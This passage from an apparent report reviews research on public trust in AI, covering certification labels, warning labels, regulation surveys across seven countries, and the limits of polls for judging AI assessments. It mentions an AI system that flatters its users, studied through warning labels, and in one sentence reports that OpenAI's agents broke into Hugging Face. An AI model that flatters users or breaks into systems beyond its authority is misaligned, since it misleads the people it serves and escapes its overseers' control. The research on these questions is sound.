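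Scientists who deliver a consensus message about AI also start at a disadvantage. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists* (2025) found that Americans viewed AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they thought AI science was causing unintended consequences. If a panel of AI scientists warned of such consequences, people might trust it more for confirming their suspicions, or they might blame its members for the problem. Politics predicted views of AI scientists much less well than views of climate scientists, so a consensus message about AI might face less partisan resistance, at least for now.

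### Certificates, seals and warnings

Labels are simpler than consensus messages because they indicate that someone else has judged a system. *Beyond Black Boxes* (De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with a label that said, in effect, that an AI system was certified as trustworthy. In the first, 128 people imagined applying for a job at a company that used a fictional AI system to evaluate applications. Those who saw the label rated the system's competence almost one point higher on a seven-point scale. In the second, with 232 people, the difference was about two points, and it was larger when the label listed the standards the system had met.

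The third experiment is the most informative because its 846 participants were a representative British sample. The label raised ratings of competence by about 0.8 points, with similar effects for a music recommender and the job system. But the comparison group read that the system had not received a label, which may have lowered their trust, so some of the difference could be a penalty for lacking one. De Almeida and colleagues did find such a penalty elsewhere in the experiment, where people who had seen one labelled system trusted the next, unlabelled one less. That reaction makes sense if only unsafe systems lack labels, but it is unfair to a small developer who has a sound system and cannot afford the audit.

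Other experiments found much weaker effects. *In seal we trust* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) reported that seals on AI systems generally did not change trust, although they raised it among people who trusted the issuing institution. But *Certification labels for trustworthy AI* (Scharowski et al., 2023), which used 12 interviews and a survey of 302 people, concluded that labels can communicate trustworthiness and ease worries about data.

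In *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025), 520 people imagined investing inherited money through an automated adviser. Some read that a reliable agency had certified the adviser, and others read that it was formally verified, meaning that a mathematical proof guaranteed it would take their investment preferences into account. Neither statement had much effect on trust or on how much people invested. Learning whether their investment had succeeded then changed their trust substantially. A single result is weak evidence of an adviser's quality, since a good adviser can lose money in a bad month. A proof is strong evidence for the property it covers, but most people cannot check it or tell how much it matters.

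The results may be mixed because people distrusted the system in the job scenario to begin with, which gave them more reason to value a certificate. Tausch and colleagues cite a theory that labels stop helping once trust passes a certain level. De Almeida and colleagues also explained in detail what their label meant and who awarded it, which could also explain some of the difference. The finding that a label's effect depends on its issuer seems the most useful for policy, because a seal from an institution that people distrust is unlikely to reassure them, however careful the audit was.

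Experience with a system may soon outweigh its certificate. *Certified But Imperfect*, a summary by the AI vendor OwnYourAI, describes an experiment in which 644 people used AI to identify bacterial infestations. Certification raised average trust from 3.19 to 3.53 before people used the system, but afterwards trust depended mainly on how well it had worked. A certified system that performed badly disappointed people more than an uncertified one that did. People also followed an unreliable system's correct advice more often when the system was certified. If the summary is accurate, that last result is better evidence for certificates than higher trust ratings, because it concerns whether people relied on the system when they should have.

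People's trust ratings can change without a matching change in their behaviour. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels on an AI system that tended to flatter its users, in a preregistered experiment with 2,610 people. Telling people about the flattery or its effects lowered their trust slightly (d between 0.11 and 0.18), but the system's advice influenced them about as much as before. A policymaker who looked only at the trust scores would think the warning had given people some protection.

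Information about government oversight has a similarly weak record. The review *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a 2023 Belgian experiment in which general information about ethical AI had little effect on trust in government AI projects or support for them. People's existing trust in government and worries about privacy predicted their answers better. The review also cites a Portuguese survey that identified transparency and strong regulation as the most important factors in building trust in government AI. Both findings can be true because people may want effective regulation but not believe an assurance that it exists.

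Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) point out in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* that studies in this area often measure trust by a general rating, without comparing it with evidence of how well the system performs. The fictional job system had no actual performance to compare, so the same label would presumably have raised trust just as much if the system had been terrible.

### What people say they want

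Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. Respondents in all seven countries strongly supported regulating AI. They also chose between pairs of invented regulatory proposals with randomly varied features, which lets researchers estimate how much each feature matters. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it put safety ahead of innovation. Their preferences for government over company self-regulation, and for international over national rules, were about a quarter as strong.

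| Country | Safety or innovation | Government or company self-regulation | International or national |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Safety | Companies, slightly | International |
| China | No clear preference | Government | National |
| Germany | Safety | Government | International |
| India | Safety, modestly | No clear preference | International |
| South Africa | Safety | No clear preference | International |
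| United Kingdom | Safety | Government | International |
| United States | Safety | Government | No clear preference |

The two leading AI powers are thus the two countries whose citizens did not favour international rules, which matters for any panel that hopes its findings will lead to a treaty. People who trusted technology companies supported regulation about as much as people who did not, and trust in government made no clear difference either. Support was higher among people who considered AI risky. Strong support for regulation is therefore not evidence that the public distrusts developers, or that it is confident in the government's ability to regulate them.

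A preference for safety may also carry little political weight. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland in June 2025. Only 31% were confident that AI would benefit humanity, but people ranked AI below problems such as war, climate change and unemployment. In a separate message test on 1,063 people, extinction was the least effective theme for mobilising them, while jobs and children were the most effective. The researchers work for organisations that want to mobilise the public on AI, so they have an interest in which messages work. They did the survey a year before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and AI may rank higher now.

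Trust in scientists varies between countries too. Cologna et al. (2025) found that the link between trust and political orientation depends on the country and on whether researchers ask about left and right or about liberal and conservative. In the United States, conservatives trust climate scientists much less than liberals do, but an AI panel should not assume that this pattern will hold elsewhere.

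### Why a poll cannot show that an assessment worked

If trust in AI rose after the Safety Report came out, the report would be only one possible cause. In 2026 people also heard about new models, cyberattacks and lawsuits. Polls taken before and after the report cannot separate their effects, because there is no similar country where people heard the same news but the report didn't come out.

The effect would probably also be too small for polls to detect. If one adult in 20 heard about a report, and it raised the share of them who trust AI by 10 percentage points, the national figure would rise by half a point. Two polls of 2,000 people can easily differ by three points through chance alone. Comparing people who have heard of the report with people who haven't doesn't solve the problem, because those who follow scientific reports probably trusted scientists more to begin with.

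Poll results also depend on which kind of trust the questions cover. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), which uses American data from 2023, treats trust in AI systems, in the industry and in its governance separately. A poll that combined them would miss the effect of a report that made people trust regulators more and companies less.

### When trust in AI ought to fall

A good assessment can lower trust in AI and still succeed. In a hypothetical example, people who know nothing about two AI systems, one reliable and one dangerous, give both a trust score of 60 out of 100. After an honest evaluator reports the difference, the scores move to 75 and 25. Average trust falls from 60 to 50, but people are now much better at telling the systems apart. A lenient evaluator who certified both might have raised the average to 80 and left people more exposed to the dangerous system.

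The lenient evaluator would score higher in many of the experiments described here, because they count more trust, support or willingness to use AI as success. By that measure, the UN Panel's finding that safety depends largely on "developer goodwill" would count as a failure if people believed it. But if the finding is right, people should trust developers' assurances less, and they have some reason to trust the Panel more because it said something powerful companies would not welcome. It is uncertain whether people give assessors credit for this. The climate experiments suggest that some will take an unwelcome consensus as a sign of bias, and none of the AI experiments tested a panel that delivered bad news.

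Gujarat's audit reform is a simpler case. Audit reports became more truthful after the reform, so residents near the factories who compared them with the old ones would have had good reason to trust the auditors more, even as they worried more about the factories.
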